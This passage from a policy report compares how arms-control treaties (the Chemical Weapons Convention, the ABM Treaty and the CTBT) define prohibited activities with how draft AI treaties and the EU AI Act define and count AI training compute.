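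By the end of 2023, the OPCW's reference list of declared chemicals had 2,236 entries, including 84 that came under Schedule 1 through the change, according to NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals* (2024). *Biological and Chemical Security After COVID-19* went further, calling for the OPCW to review both the schedules and the declaration processes because of the Novichoks. In 2018, the Scientific Advisory Board had already recommended reviewing the schedules because chemistry and the chemical industry had changed a great deal in the quarter century since negotiators finalised them. It also recommended closing possible loopholes for variants of listed molecules, such as those with a different isotope of one atom.

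### Can inspectors verify purpose?

Critics of the general purpose criterion argue that inspectors can't verify a purpose. The convention addresses this problem by adding criteria for type and quantity, which inspectors can check, but this approach works much better for small amounts than for large ones.

A few kilograms of a Schedule 1 agent stand out in a research laboratory, but some plants produce more than 100,000 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year. If the meters at such a plant are accurate to within 0.5%, the uncertainty is at least 500 tonnes, more than twice the threshold for inspecting a site. The declaration wouldn't reveal a loss of that size either, because states report Schedule 3 production only in broad ranges, the highest of which is "above 100,000 tonnes". In its 2018 report, the Scientific Advisory Board asked whether it was technically feasible to monitor production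 on this scale accurately.

The board noted that many plants make highly potent drugs or toxins in quantities below the thresholds. A threshold set in tonnes can miss the production of a substance that is dangerous in milligrams.

Inspections are also infrequent at many sites. For Schedule 3 sites and plants making unlisted chemicals, the yearly limit for each country is three inspections plus 5% of its declared sites, or 20 inspections, whichever is lower. A country with 1,000 such sites gets at most 20, so the average site is inspected at most once every 50 years. The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections worldwide in 2024, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Inspectors choose sites partly at random, which helps deter cheating, but a government willing to take a small risk could misuse a civilian plant briefly between inspections.

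Routine inspections also cover only sites that governments declare. The OPCW finished overseeing the destruction of all declared stockpiles in 2023, but some states had not declared everything. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and in 2025 the OPCW was still verifying Syria's declarations and dealing with any chemical weapons that might remain. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017, the year before the Salisbury attack.

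The convention addresses hidden sites through challenge inspections. Under Article IX, any party can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another party's territory, declared or not, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote against it within 12 hours. The inspected state may protect unrelated secrets, for instance by covering equipment or removing papers, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying.

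No state is known to have ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that requests one has to name a location, and it may have to reveal intelligence or risk finding nothing. It may also expect the other side to request an inspection in return. Critics conclude that the convention's strongest instrument has little practical effect.

Supporters reply that the possibility of an inspection can deter cheating even if nobody asks for one, and that states have found other ways to get evidence. Britain invited OPCW experts to collect samples after the Salisbury attack, and OPCW teams investigated attacks in Syria. Deterrence is hard to demonstrate, since a state that gives up a secret programme has no reason to announce it. The investigations are better evidence for the criterion, but they took place after someone had used a chemical as a weapon, when its purpose was not in much doubt.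 We can learn little from them about whether inspectors could recognise a weapons programme that still looked like ordinary industry.

Article XV lets the parties change the schedules through a faster procedure, but it excludes the annex on challenge inspections. Making those inspections easier would therefore require the hardest amendment procedure, in which a single negative vote defeats a change.

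## Missile-defence tests and nuclear explosions: two definitions that left disputes open

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 both restrict testing. Inspectors can return to a bomber or a chemical stockpile, but a test lasts minutes at most, and outsiders can usually observe it only through radar or seismographs. The ABM Treaty's parties spent years refining their definition of a forbidden test, while the CTBT's negotiators decided not to include one.

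### What the ABM Treaty defined

The ABM Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), the reasoning was that a country facing such a defence might build more missiles to overwhelm it. The treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defended areas each, with up to 100 interceptors in each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one area each. Ordinary air defences remained legal, although they also use missiles, launchers and radars.

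Article II of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) defines an ABM system by its function, as a system "to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory". It describes such systems as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. A missile or radar counts if its owner built and deployed it for an ABM role, or if it is "of a type tested in an ABM mode". The second criterion is a type rule, like those SALT II later applied to missiles.

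Article V bans developing, testing or deploying sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based ABM systems. Article VI forbids giving other missiles, launchers and radars the capability to counter strategic missiles, or testing them in an ABM mode. The other side can observe a flight test, but capability is hard to judge from outside, since any radar that can track a fast aircraft at long range may have some ability to track a warhead.

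In Agreed Statement F, the two governments set a numerical limit on phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically. Neither side could deploy one if its average power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres exceeded three million, except in places the treaty allowed or for tracking objects in space.

The Soviet Union relied on that exemption for a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. American analysts thought it was an early-warning radar, which the treaty allowed only on the edge of the country and facing outward. Satellites could not check the radar's purpose, but they could check its location and orientation, and both broke the treaty's rules for early-warning radars. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989.

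### "Tested in an ABM mode"

The treaty uses this phrase without explaining it. On 7 April 1972, seven weeks before the signing, the American delegation listed events that it would regard as such tests. The list is among the unilateral statements in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). The Soviet Union could see from it what the United States would object to, but the list did not bind the Soviet Union.

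In 1973 and 1974 the United States saw the radar of a Soviet air-defence system, the SA-5, tracking ballistic missiles in flight, and objected. The Soviet Union replied that the radar was there for range safety and instrumentation, a use that the American list exempted. The activity stopped after the United States raised it in the Standing Consultative Commission, and in 1978 the two sides agreed on a joint definition in the Commission's *Agreed Statement*.

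| Equipment | What counts in the American list of 1972 | What counts in the joint statement of 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher | It launches an ABM interceptor | The same |
| Missile | It flies against a target with a strategic missile's trajectory, flies in conjunction with an ABM test at the same range, or flies too high for air defence | An ABM radar guides it in an interception, successful or not, or guides it after launch from an ABM launcher |
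| Radar | It measures such a target during re-entry, or takes measurements in conjunction with an ABM test at the same range | It guides an ABM interceptor while tracking it or the target, or tracks a strategic missile in conjunction with an ABM radar that is guiding an interceptor |
| Exempt | Radars for range safety or instrumentation | Radars for early warning, space tracking or treaty verification, and radars built and used only as test instruments |

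The joint statement is much clearer about accidental cases. If a strategic missile crosses the field of view of a radar doing its ordinary job, this alone doesn't make the radar an ABM radar. *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim*, from the American side, distinguishes a missile passing through a radar's field of view from the radar tracking it. *Statement by Commissioner Ustinov*, from the Soviet side, matches it. The parties also promised not to use air-defence radars to measure strategic missiles at test ranges, which directly addressed the SA-5 complaint.

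But the 1978 definition is partly circular. Testing a missile in an ABM mode can make it an ABM interceptor, yet the definition describes such testing mostly as something ABM interceptors and ABM radars do together. Suppose a state fires an air-defence missile, guided by an air-defence radar, at a target that flies like a strategic warhead. Under the American list, the missile has been tested in an ABM mode. Read literally, the 1978 criteria don't cover the test because no ABM radar took part, so the objecting side would have to rely on the general ban in Article VI.

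The statement also left interceptors that need no ABM radar for "additional discussion and agreement". The issue became practical in 1984, when the US Army destroyed a dummy warhead with an interceptor that found its target by infrared sensor.

### The fight over "other physical principles"

The negotiators of 1972 knew that lasers might one day replace interceptors. Agreed Statement D covers future ABM systems "based on other physical principles" whose components can substitute for interceptors, launchers or radars. It makes specific limits on those systems subject to discussion in the commission and agreement by amendment. SALT II later left its criteria for future bombers to the same commission.

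In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defence that included lasers and weapons in space. In October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed tests of such technology. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, had prepared the argument. Within days, Secretary of State George Shultz said this broad reading was justified but promised that the programme would follow the narrow one.

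The broad reading treats the list in Article II as complete, so an "ABM system" means only interceptors, launchers and radars of the kinds known in 1972. Article V's ban on testing in space therefore doesn't cover lasers. Supporters of this reading argued that Agreed Statement D would be unnecessary if the treaty already covered new technology. They also argued that the word "created" implied permission to develop and test new systems, since a weapon can't be created any other way. Even under this reading, deployment required Soviet agreement.

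On the narrow reading, the function defines the system, and the list only describes what such systems consisted of in 1972. Article V then bans testing any space-based system that performs that function, including lasers. Agreed Statement D still has a purpose, because its opening words tie it to Article III, which covers the fixed, land-based systems that the treaty permits. It prohibits a state from deploying a fixed laser at its permitted site without agreement but allows research on one.

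The text supports the narrow reading, mainly because "currently" would be pointless before a closed list. The drafters could have prevented the dispute by adding "whatever technology they use" to Article V, and anyone who defines AI training by today's methods may want to include a similar phrase.

The choice of reading affected how much hardware the United States could test. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*, which argues for the broad reading, objects that under the narrow one the United States could not realistically test missile-tracking devices in space or try out space-based rockets under real conditions. The rockets are an odd example because a rocket that rams a missile looks very much like an interceptor missile. Even the broad reading needed a further argument to allow them, namely that the rocket's sensors made it something new.

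The commission never settled the question. At the Reykjavik summit of 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev wanted tests of space-based defences confined to the laboratory, Ronald Reagan refused, and the talks ended without agreement. Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, studied the record and reported in March 1987 that the Senate had consented to the treaty on the narrow reading. Congress then withheld money for tests that went beyond that reading, and the Clinton administration confirmed it in 1993. The Soviet Union got the interpretation it wanted because Congress controlled the budget, a check that a treaty partner with a weaker legislature might not have provided.

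### Drawing the line by speed

By then Washington wanted better defences against shorter-range missiles, such as those Iraq had fired in 1991. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains that the United States opened talks because the treaty drew no precise line between these "theatre" defences and the strategic ones it limited. The talks produced a set of documents signed in New York on 26 September 1997. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Agreements on ABM & START Treaties* (1997) names the signatories as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine.

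Interceptors with a top speed of 3 kilometres a second or less were legal as long as nobody tested them against a target that flew faster than 5 kilometres a second or had a range above 3,500 kilometres. The same target limits applied to faster interceptors, but meeting them didn't guarantee compliance, and each country had to judge whether its own faster systems were legal.

The two target limits are nearly the same limit. Ignoring air resistance, the lowest launch speed v that carries a missile a distance d over the ground is

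v² = gR × 2s / (1 + s), where s = sin(d / 2R)

Here g is the acceleration of gravity, R is the Earth's radius, and the angle is in radians. A missile needs a speed of about 5.2 kilometres a second to travel 3,500 kilometres, and about 7.2 kilometres a second to travel an intercontinental range of 10,000 kilometres. The numbers therefore fall in a real gap between theatre and intercontinental missiles, and other countries can measure both speed and range in a test.

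Limits on test targets are a weaker guide to what an interceptor could do in a war. A 3-kilometre-a-second interceptor meeting a 5-kilometre-a-second target head on closes at 8 kilometres a second. If its sensor first detects the target at 100 kilometres, it has 12.5 seconds to steer. Against an intercontinental warhead, it would have just under 10. The shorter time makes interception harder, but an interceptor tested only against slower targets might still succeed some of the time.

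The 1997 agreements never took effect. President Clinton did not submit them to the Senate, where opponents objected to preserving what they considered an outdated treaty.

In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice that Article XV requires, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002. Sharper definitions would not have saved the treaty, because Bush wanted to defend the whole country against attack by smaller states, which Article I prohibited under any interpretation. The treaty had lasted thirty years even though one key phrase was undefined for the first six and another was in dispute for eight, which suggests that governments that want a treaty can tolerate considerable ambiguity in it.

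### Why the test-ban treaty does not define an explosion

Article I of the CTBT bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". No article defines either term, as the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis points out in NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026).

A 1963 treaty had already banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. When negotiations on the remaining underground tests began in 1994, the nuclear powers wanted to keep some very small ones, which help to check that ageing warheads are safe, but they disagreed on the size. The United States at first wanted to allow yields up to the equivalent of about 1.8 kilograms of TNT, while Russia and France wanted limits thousands of times higher. Many states without nuclear weapons objected to any allowance, because a treaty meant to ban tests would then have permitted small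 ones.

In August 1995 France and then the United States dropped their proposed allowances and called for a ban on explosions of any size. The other nuclear powers accepted this position over the following year. The zero-yield standard, as it is called, rests on these statements and on the word "any" in the treaty. The American government later told the Senate that it had considered a technical definition unnecessary and probably problematic. Negotiators would have had to reopen the dispute over how large an explosion to allow, or list every permitted laboratory experiment.

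Negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty were already short of time and struggling to agree. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts that the talks ended in August 1996 without the consensus that the Conference on Disarmament requires, and that the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty by vote on 10 September.

### What zero yield means

As the United States applies it, the standard allows some release of nuclear energy, provided the chain reaction doesn't sustain itself. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split others. Let k be the average number of new splits that each split causes. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. With k at 0.9, one starting split leads to ten in all. Experiments that keep k below 1 are called subcritical, and the United States has continued to do them since its last nuclear explosion in 1992.

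When each split causes more than one further split on average, the reaction grows very fast. If the number of splits doubles with each generation, the reaction releases the energy of one kilogram of TNT after about 57 generations and of one kiloton after about 77. A generation in bomb material lasts roughly ten billionths of a second, so the 20 generations between those two yields take about a fifth of a microsecond.

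Any permitted yield above zero would therefore be an arbitrary point on a steep curve, whereas k = 1 is a physical boundary. That gives it a firmer basis than the 20% line for uranium. But an inspector can measure enrichment from a sample, and outsiders have no comparable way to measure k in another country's tunnel.

The word "explosion" doesn't establish this boundary by itself. Lewis suggests that China and Russia may think the treaty allows small chain reactions if they release little enough energy. A government could argue that an energy release weaker than a firecracker's is not an explosion in the ordinary sense of the word. The negotiating history is evidence against this reading, and a Russian official told the Duma, before it ratified the treaty in 2000, that such experiments would contradict the treaty. But a government can disavow an official's statement more easily than a definition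 it has ratified.

### Why very small tests are hard to detect

The treaty's monitoring network will have 337 facilities to detect shocks in the ground, sea and air and to sample the air for radioactive traces. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's preparatory organisation, told Kommersant in November 2026 that more than 90% of the network was ready.

Soviet tests in hard rock give a rule of thumb for the seismic magnitude m of an underground explosion with a yield of Y kilotons:

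m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

A one-kiloton explosion produces a magnitude of about 4.5, which the network can detect almost anywhere. Five tonnes produce about 2.7, similar to many mine blasts and small earthquakes. For one kilogram the formula gives a magnitude near zero, though it is hardly reliable at yields so far below those of the tests it is based on.

A state can also muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, so that the blast presses less hard on the rock. This is called decoupling. In 1966 the United States fired a device with a 380-tonne yield in a salt cavity in Mississippi, and the cavity weakened the seismic signal by a factor of about 70. Digging such a cavity secretly is difficult, and radioactive gas may leak out. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA, the agency responsible for American warheads, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve detection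 of low-yield tests (NNSA, 2026). According to KTNV's *Nevada test site experiment develops tools to counter 'decoupled' nuclear blasts*, the experiment also used radioactive tracers.

On-site inspections could settle some doubtful cases, but the treaty allows them only once it is in force. That requires ratification by 44 listed states, and 35 have done so, according to Kommersant. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Meanwhile, inspectors are limited to practice exercises. In November 2026, about 250 experts searched the Namibian desert for signs of a staged test, the third such exercise since 2008, according to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026).

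### The accusations

In 2019 and again in 2024, the United States accused Russia of low-yield tests, which Russia denied. On 6 February 2026 American under-secretary of state Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, had prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons, and had used decoupling to hide its activities. China called the claims "outright lies".

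Lewis found no sign of an explosion near the Chinese test site in the public seismic data, and the treaty organisation said it had seen no seismic evidence of a test. TASS's *US Department of State claims that Russia, China conducted nuclear tests* reports that on 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor, which he considered inconsistent with an earthquake. He also dismissed the possibility of a mining incident, according to TAG24's *US says ready to hold low-yield nuclear tests amid explosive China charges*.

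By the rule of thumb above, that magnitude fits a blast of about five tonnes in solid rock, or nearly 400 tonnes if a cavity muffled it as well as the Mississippi cavity did. The second figure agrees with DiNanno's "hundreds of tons", but that match doesn't show that a cavity existed or that the explosion was nuclear. Washington may have other intelligence, but the public evidence doesn't establish a nuclear test.

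The word "testing" has also caused confusion. In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, note that some people took this to mean explosions and others missiles, and that later statements by senior officials didn't clear it up. In February, Yeaw ruled out a return to huge atmospheric explosions but said, in RFE/RL's paraphrase, that Washington would not keep to strict zero yield if others did not.

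Moscow says it still observes its testing moratorium. Its foreign ministry, quoted by Interfax (2026) in September, repeated President Putin's warning that Russia would respond if the United States or another party carried out *naturnye* (roughly, live or full-scale) nuclear tests. Putin did not specify how large a test would have to be to count. On 15 November the Russian diplomat Mikhail Ulyanov said it would be "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing, according to Panamericana's *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares*. Four days later Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks.

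### Would a definition have helped?

Leaving "nuclear explosion" undefined helped produce a treaty that 188 states have signed. It also left them without a yield limit to test up to. A limit of two kilograms of explosive yield would have made every experiment below it lawful, and inspectors would have struggled to tell two kilograms from two hundred. A definition based on energy released could also have covered activities nobody meant to ban, such as laser fusion research. The general ban has held up well for explosions that outsiders can detect. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before 1996 and fewer than a dozen since, and the later tests were all by countries that had not signed. Moratoriums and the political consequences of testing probably explain more of that record than the treaty's wording does.

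Under the CTBT, an accused government can deny the event, or admit it and deny that it was an explosion. A sentence banning any self-sustaining chain reaction in a weapons experiment would have removed the second defence. It would also have given Russia and China a clear occasion to object in 1996, when it would have been useful to know whether they did. Yeaw calls the treaty "basically a fig leaf" because its monitoring can't detect very low yields, and he has a point about that limit.

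So far, though, the public dispute is about facts, and China denies testing at all. Access to the experiments would help more than a better definition, which would not make a magnitude 2.75 tremor easier to interpret. In 2023 the head of the NNSA offered to work with other nuclear powers on monitoring each other's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors. A neutron detector next to the experiment could show whether the chain reaction grew or died out, which a seismograph can't do for an event that small.

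## How draft AI treaties and existing AI laws define training

The European Union, California and New York all attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, but none of their laws defines "train". The EU's AI Act comes closest, because it defines training data as data for "fitting" a system's learnable parameters. A draft treaty and a regulation that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 both define training directly.

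### A training run in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues published the most developed draft treaty in November 2025 and later revised it. They work in the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Article II of the draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" (essentially its weights) by gradient-based "or other search/learning methods".

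The phrase about other methods covers training without a backward pass. Evolutionary search, for example, uses only forward passes: the software makes random changes to the weights, tests each variant and keeps the best. An inspector who looked only for backward passes would miss such a run, but the definition would still cover it.

The draft then lists examples, such as fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play, in which a model learns by competing against itself. The list begins with "including", which leaves room for new methods more clearly than the ABM Treaty's "currently consisting of".

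The verb "optimizes" is less clear. Engineers often compress a finished model by rounding its weights, and some rounding methods search for the values that lose the least accuracy. The draft's literal wording covers that search, even though compression usually makes the model slightly worse.

The definition excludes methods that do not change a model's weights. Similarly, the draft's definition of "methods used to create frontier models" includes post-training but excludes prompting. People could therefore keep improving the performance of old models with better prompts. Scher and colleagues accept this because they doubt that 2025 models could do catastrophic harm through inference. They write that if a future model could, governments would have to control inference as well, with more invasive measures.

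### Old models and repeated runs

The draft treats any training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training, which has a lower limit than training a new model. Without this rule, a company could continue pre-training an old model for months under the higher limit.

Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have released the weights of many of them, so they think it is too late to stop people from using these models but still feasible to prevent large modifications. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues explain the lower limit as a rule for these old models, but the clause applies to every post-training run, including runs on models that companies train lawfully after the agreement.

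The limits apply to each run, and Articles II and IV contain no rule for adding successive runs together. Twelve runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP on the same model total 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP, which exceeds the post-training limit, but none is large enough that its owner must report it. An inspector could argue that they were one run in twelve parts. The draft doesn't specify how long a pause must last before a new run begins.

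### The presumption about purpose

The draft defines superintelligence by capability, as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test a model for that, so under the draft, unauthorised AI development that violates the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

The nuclear safeguards system has a milder version of this idea, since an inspector who finds uranium missing doesn't have to prove what it was for. The assumption can have more serious consequences in the AI draft. According to MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, Article XII lets states respond to credible evidence of attempts to build superintelligence with sanctions and, in an extreme case, with targeted cyber or military action. An unauthorised training run above a limit could serve as that evidence.

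Under START, the owner of a large bomber could show that it wasn't a heavy bomber. Article II of the AI draft contains no such step, although a separate article on disputes gives an accused state five days to answer an inquiry. On a strict reading, the presumption could cover a university that failed to report a run of 2 × 10²² FLOP, which would take about two weeks on a cluster that MIRI compares to a well-funded university lab's. The drafters would give up little by adding a right of rebuttal, and it would make the clause easier for governments to accept.

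### The limits and the 16-chip cluster

The draft limits hardware as well as training. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, common Nvidia data-centre chips, must be in a declared facility that inspectors monitor. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

One H100 performs at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 16 perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶. Dividing each limit by that speed shows how long the largest unmonitored cluster would need to reach it:

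| Limit | Consequence of exceeding it | Time on 16 H100s at full use |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | The owner must report the run and get approval | 7.3 days |
| 10²³ FLOP, post-training | Ban | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, any training | Ban | 2 years |

Scher and colleagues get the same figures of a week and two years by assuming, more realistically, that the chips run at half of peak speed but use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes a two-year run as longer than any before it and possibly detectable.

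The middle row is less reassuring, because someone with an unmonitored cluster could break the post-training limit in under three months, and post-training an existing model is the cheapest way to get a more capable one. Lowering the permitted cluster size would lengthen that time, but the drafters already expect clusters of 16 chips to be hard to find.

The rule on clusters depends on the hardware's capability, while the rule on runs depends on how the owner uses it. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, are in machines connected by links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on a job. The cluster rule also covers any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, which makes it harder to spread a banned run over many small sites.

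Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer must hand over its code, give supervised access to its data, and use only techniques on an approved list. The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers, has another version of the clause, *Article IV*. It lets a run go ahead if the international agency hasn't replied within 30 days, though the agency can extend the deadline. This default approval favours the developer, while the two-inspector rule lets each superpower veto the other's medium-sized training runs.

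MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and calls its 10²⁴ limit a gamble. It cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years from now would produce a model as capable as a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would today. For this reason, the agreement would let the head of its technical body lower a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

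### The treaties that the drafters cite

The draft lists precedents for most of its articles. For limits on training, Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. They also cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as evidence that states have accepted limits below what they already had. Under that treaty, the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships to meet limits on displacement.

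The precedents cited for consolidating and declaring chips are START's exchange of data on weapon locations and the inspection of chemical weapons factories. The precedents cited for monitoring chips in use are the missile-test data that START's parties shared and the IAEA's network of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras.

They write that a precedent "demonstrates that the plan can be effectuated, not that it will be effective". Their arguments that the plan would be effective are mostly specific to AI.

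Article II, which defines a training run, lists no precedents. The drafters adapted their definition of AI from an American whistleblower bill and borrowed the term "national technical means" from arms control. Their examples of numerical limits all concern quantities that the parties already knew how to define, such as warheads, tonnage and explosive yield. Measuring such quantities could still cause disputes. The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years about whether Soviet tests had exceeded the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's limit of 150 kilotons, and the treaty took effect only in 1990, after they had agreed on better ways to measure yield.

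### Other treaty proposals

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), avoids the distinction between training and inference. It proposes banning the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulating those above 10²¹. Because even using a banned model would be illegal, an inspector who finds one wouldn't need to know whether the chips are training it or running it.

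Miotti's draft is simpler, but it would require companies and the public to give up every model above the line, including those that millions of people already use, and owners of downloaded copies would have to delete them. The MIRI draft lets people keep existing models, so unlike Miotti's draft, it needs a definition of training.

Miotti's draft is also unclear about how to count compute toward its thresholds. It applies them to the compute "required to develop" a system, which could mean the amount the developer used or the least that would have sufficed. It defines compute broadly enough to include the resources for running a model, but has no rule on whether these count toward the thresholds.

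*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found that their lowest thresholds ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of ten thousand. For models above these thresholds, some proposals would require safety audits, while others would permit them only in a joint international laboratory. One proposal would also ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

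Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that would require audits of developers above a threshold and let a network of national AI safety institutes pause those developers' work if the risks were unacceptable. They report disagreement over whether a threshold should count only pre-training or also include post-training and inference. Two proposals with the same numerical threshold could therefore cover quite different models.

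### What the EU counts

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, but it doesn't prohibit training runs, whatever their size. The rules for counting training compute are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give authoritative interpretations of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

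Under the guidelines, a model probably counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. According to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines by the law firm Orrick, the Commission first proposed 10²² FLOP. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that its examples below 10²³ were research models by universities and non-profit groups. A model's abilities override the compute threshold, so one that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if it took 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

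The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", so the company must test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training starts. It may argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but it bears the burden of proof and can't cite its safety measures. This is a rebuttable presumption like START's rule for large bombers, except that a regulator decides instead of the rival government.

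For the higher threshold, a company should count all the computation that contributed to the model's capabilities before release:

| Computation | Does it count toward 10²⁵? |
|---|---|
| Passes that lead to weight updates | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges or starts from | Yes |
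| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one (distillation) | No |
| Training helper models, such as one that scores answers | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Failed experiments that only taught the researchers something | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Under the second row, some inference counts toward the total. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. If the model has N parameters and the ten chosen answers contain T tokens, generating all 100 takes about 20NT operations and training on the ten takes 6NT. The total is 26NT, and more than three-quarters of it is inference.

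For models below the systemic-risk class, the Commission defines training compute more narrowly, as computation "directly contributing to parameter updates". The same work might come to only 6NT under that definition. The amount counted as training can therefore differ by a factor of four within the same document, depending on which threshold the company is checking.

The distillation rule is generous because a small model can get much of its ability from a parent model that took 100 times more computation to train, and none of that computation counts. The Commission may have had a practical reason, since a developer who distills another company's model usually can't find out how much computation was used to train it.

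### Estimating the total

A company may count the operations from the model's size and its data, with the 6NT rule, or work from the hardware. The hardware formula is

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips (no longer the number of parameters), L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the average share of that speed in use. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained an image model for 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 300 trillion operations a second, and used half of that speed on average. That gives 200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5, or about 10²³ FLOP.

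Compute estimates need to be accurate only to within 30%. A company that reports 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used 1.2 × 10²⁵, so it could in good faith report a figure below a threshold it had passed. That error is tolerable when the consequence is paperwork. A treaty that treated the excess as an attempt to build superintelligence would need a smaller margin of error, or a buffer below the limit.

The texts also disagree about numerical precision. Chips can work with 8-bit, 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, and shorter numbers are faster but less exact. The Commission counts every operation once, whatever its format. The MIRI draft counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Miotti's draft defines FLOP as 32-bit operations only. If equivalence depends on the number of bits, as in the MIRI draft's measure of chip capacity, a run of 10²⁴ operations counts as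 follows:

| Format | MIRI draft | EU guidelines | Miotti's draft, read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 0 |
| 16-bit | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 0 |
| 32-bit | 2 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |

Developers now train large models mostly with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, so Miotti's definition, read literally, would exempt most of this training. The MIRI rule removes any advantage from switching to shorter numbers.

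### When someone else modifies the model

The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run, no matter how its developer later changes it. The developer therefore can't restart the count of training compute by pausing, which might be possible under the MIRI draft.

Another company that modifies the model becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the computation that went into the original. If the company can't find out or estimate that amount, the cutoff is one-third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models.

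This relative limit can be much looser than MIRI's fixed one. A company could use up to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify DeepSeek-R1, a third of the compute used to train that model, before becoming a provider in the EU. That is 13 times as much as the MIRI draft would allow in a single run.

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example of training between the two limits, in which the information company Thomson Reuters retrained Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The final run took three weeks on at most 368 Nvidia B200 chips and cost under $450,000. The model's average score on the company's own tests rose from 73.0 to 78.5, ahead of several newer models from larger developers, although its coding score fell.

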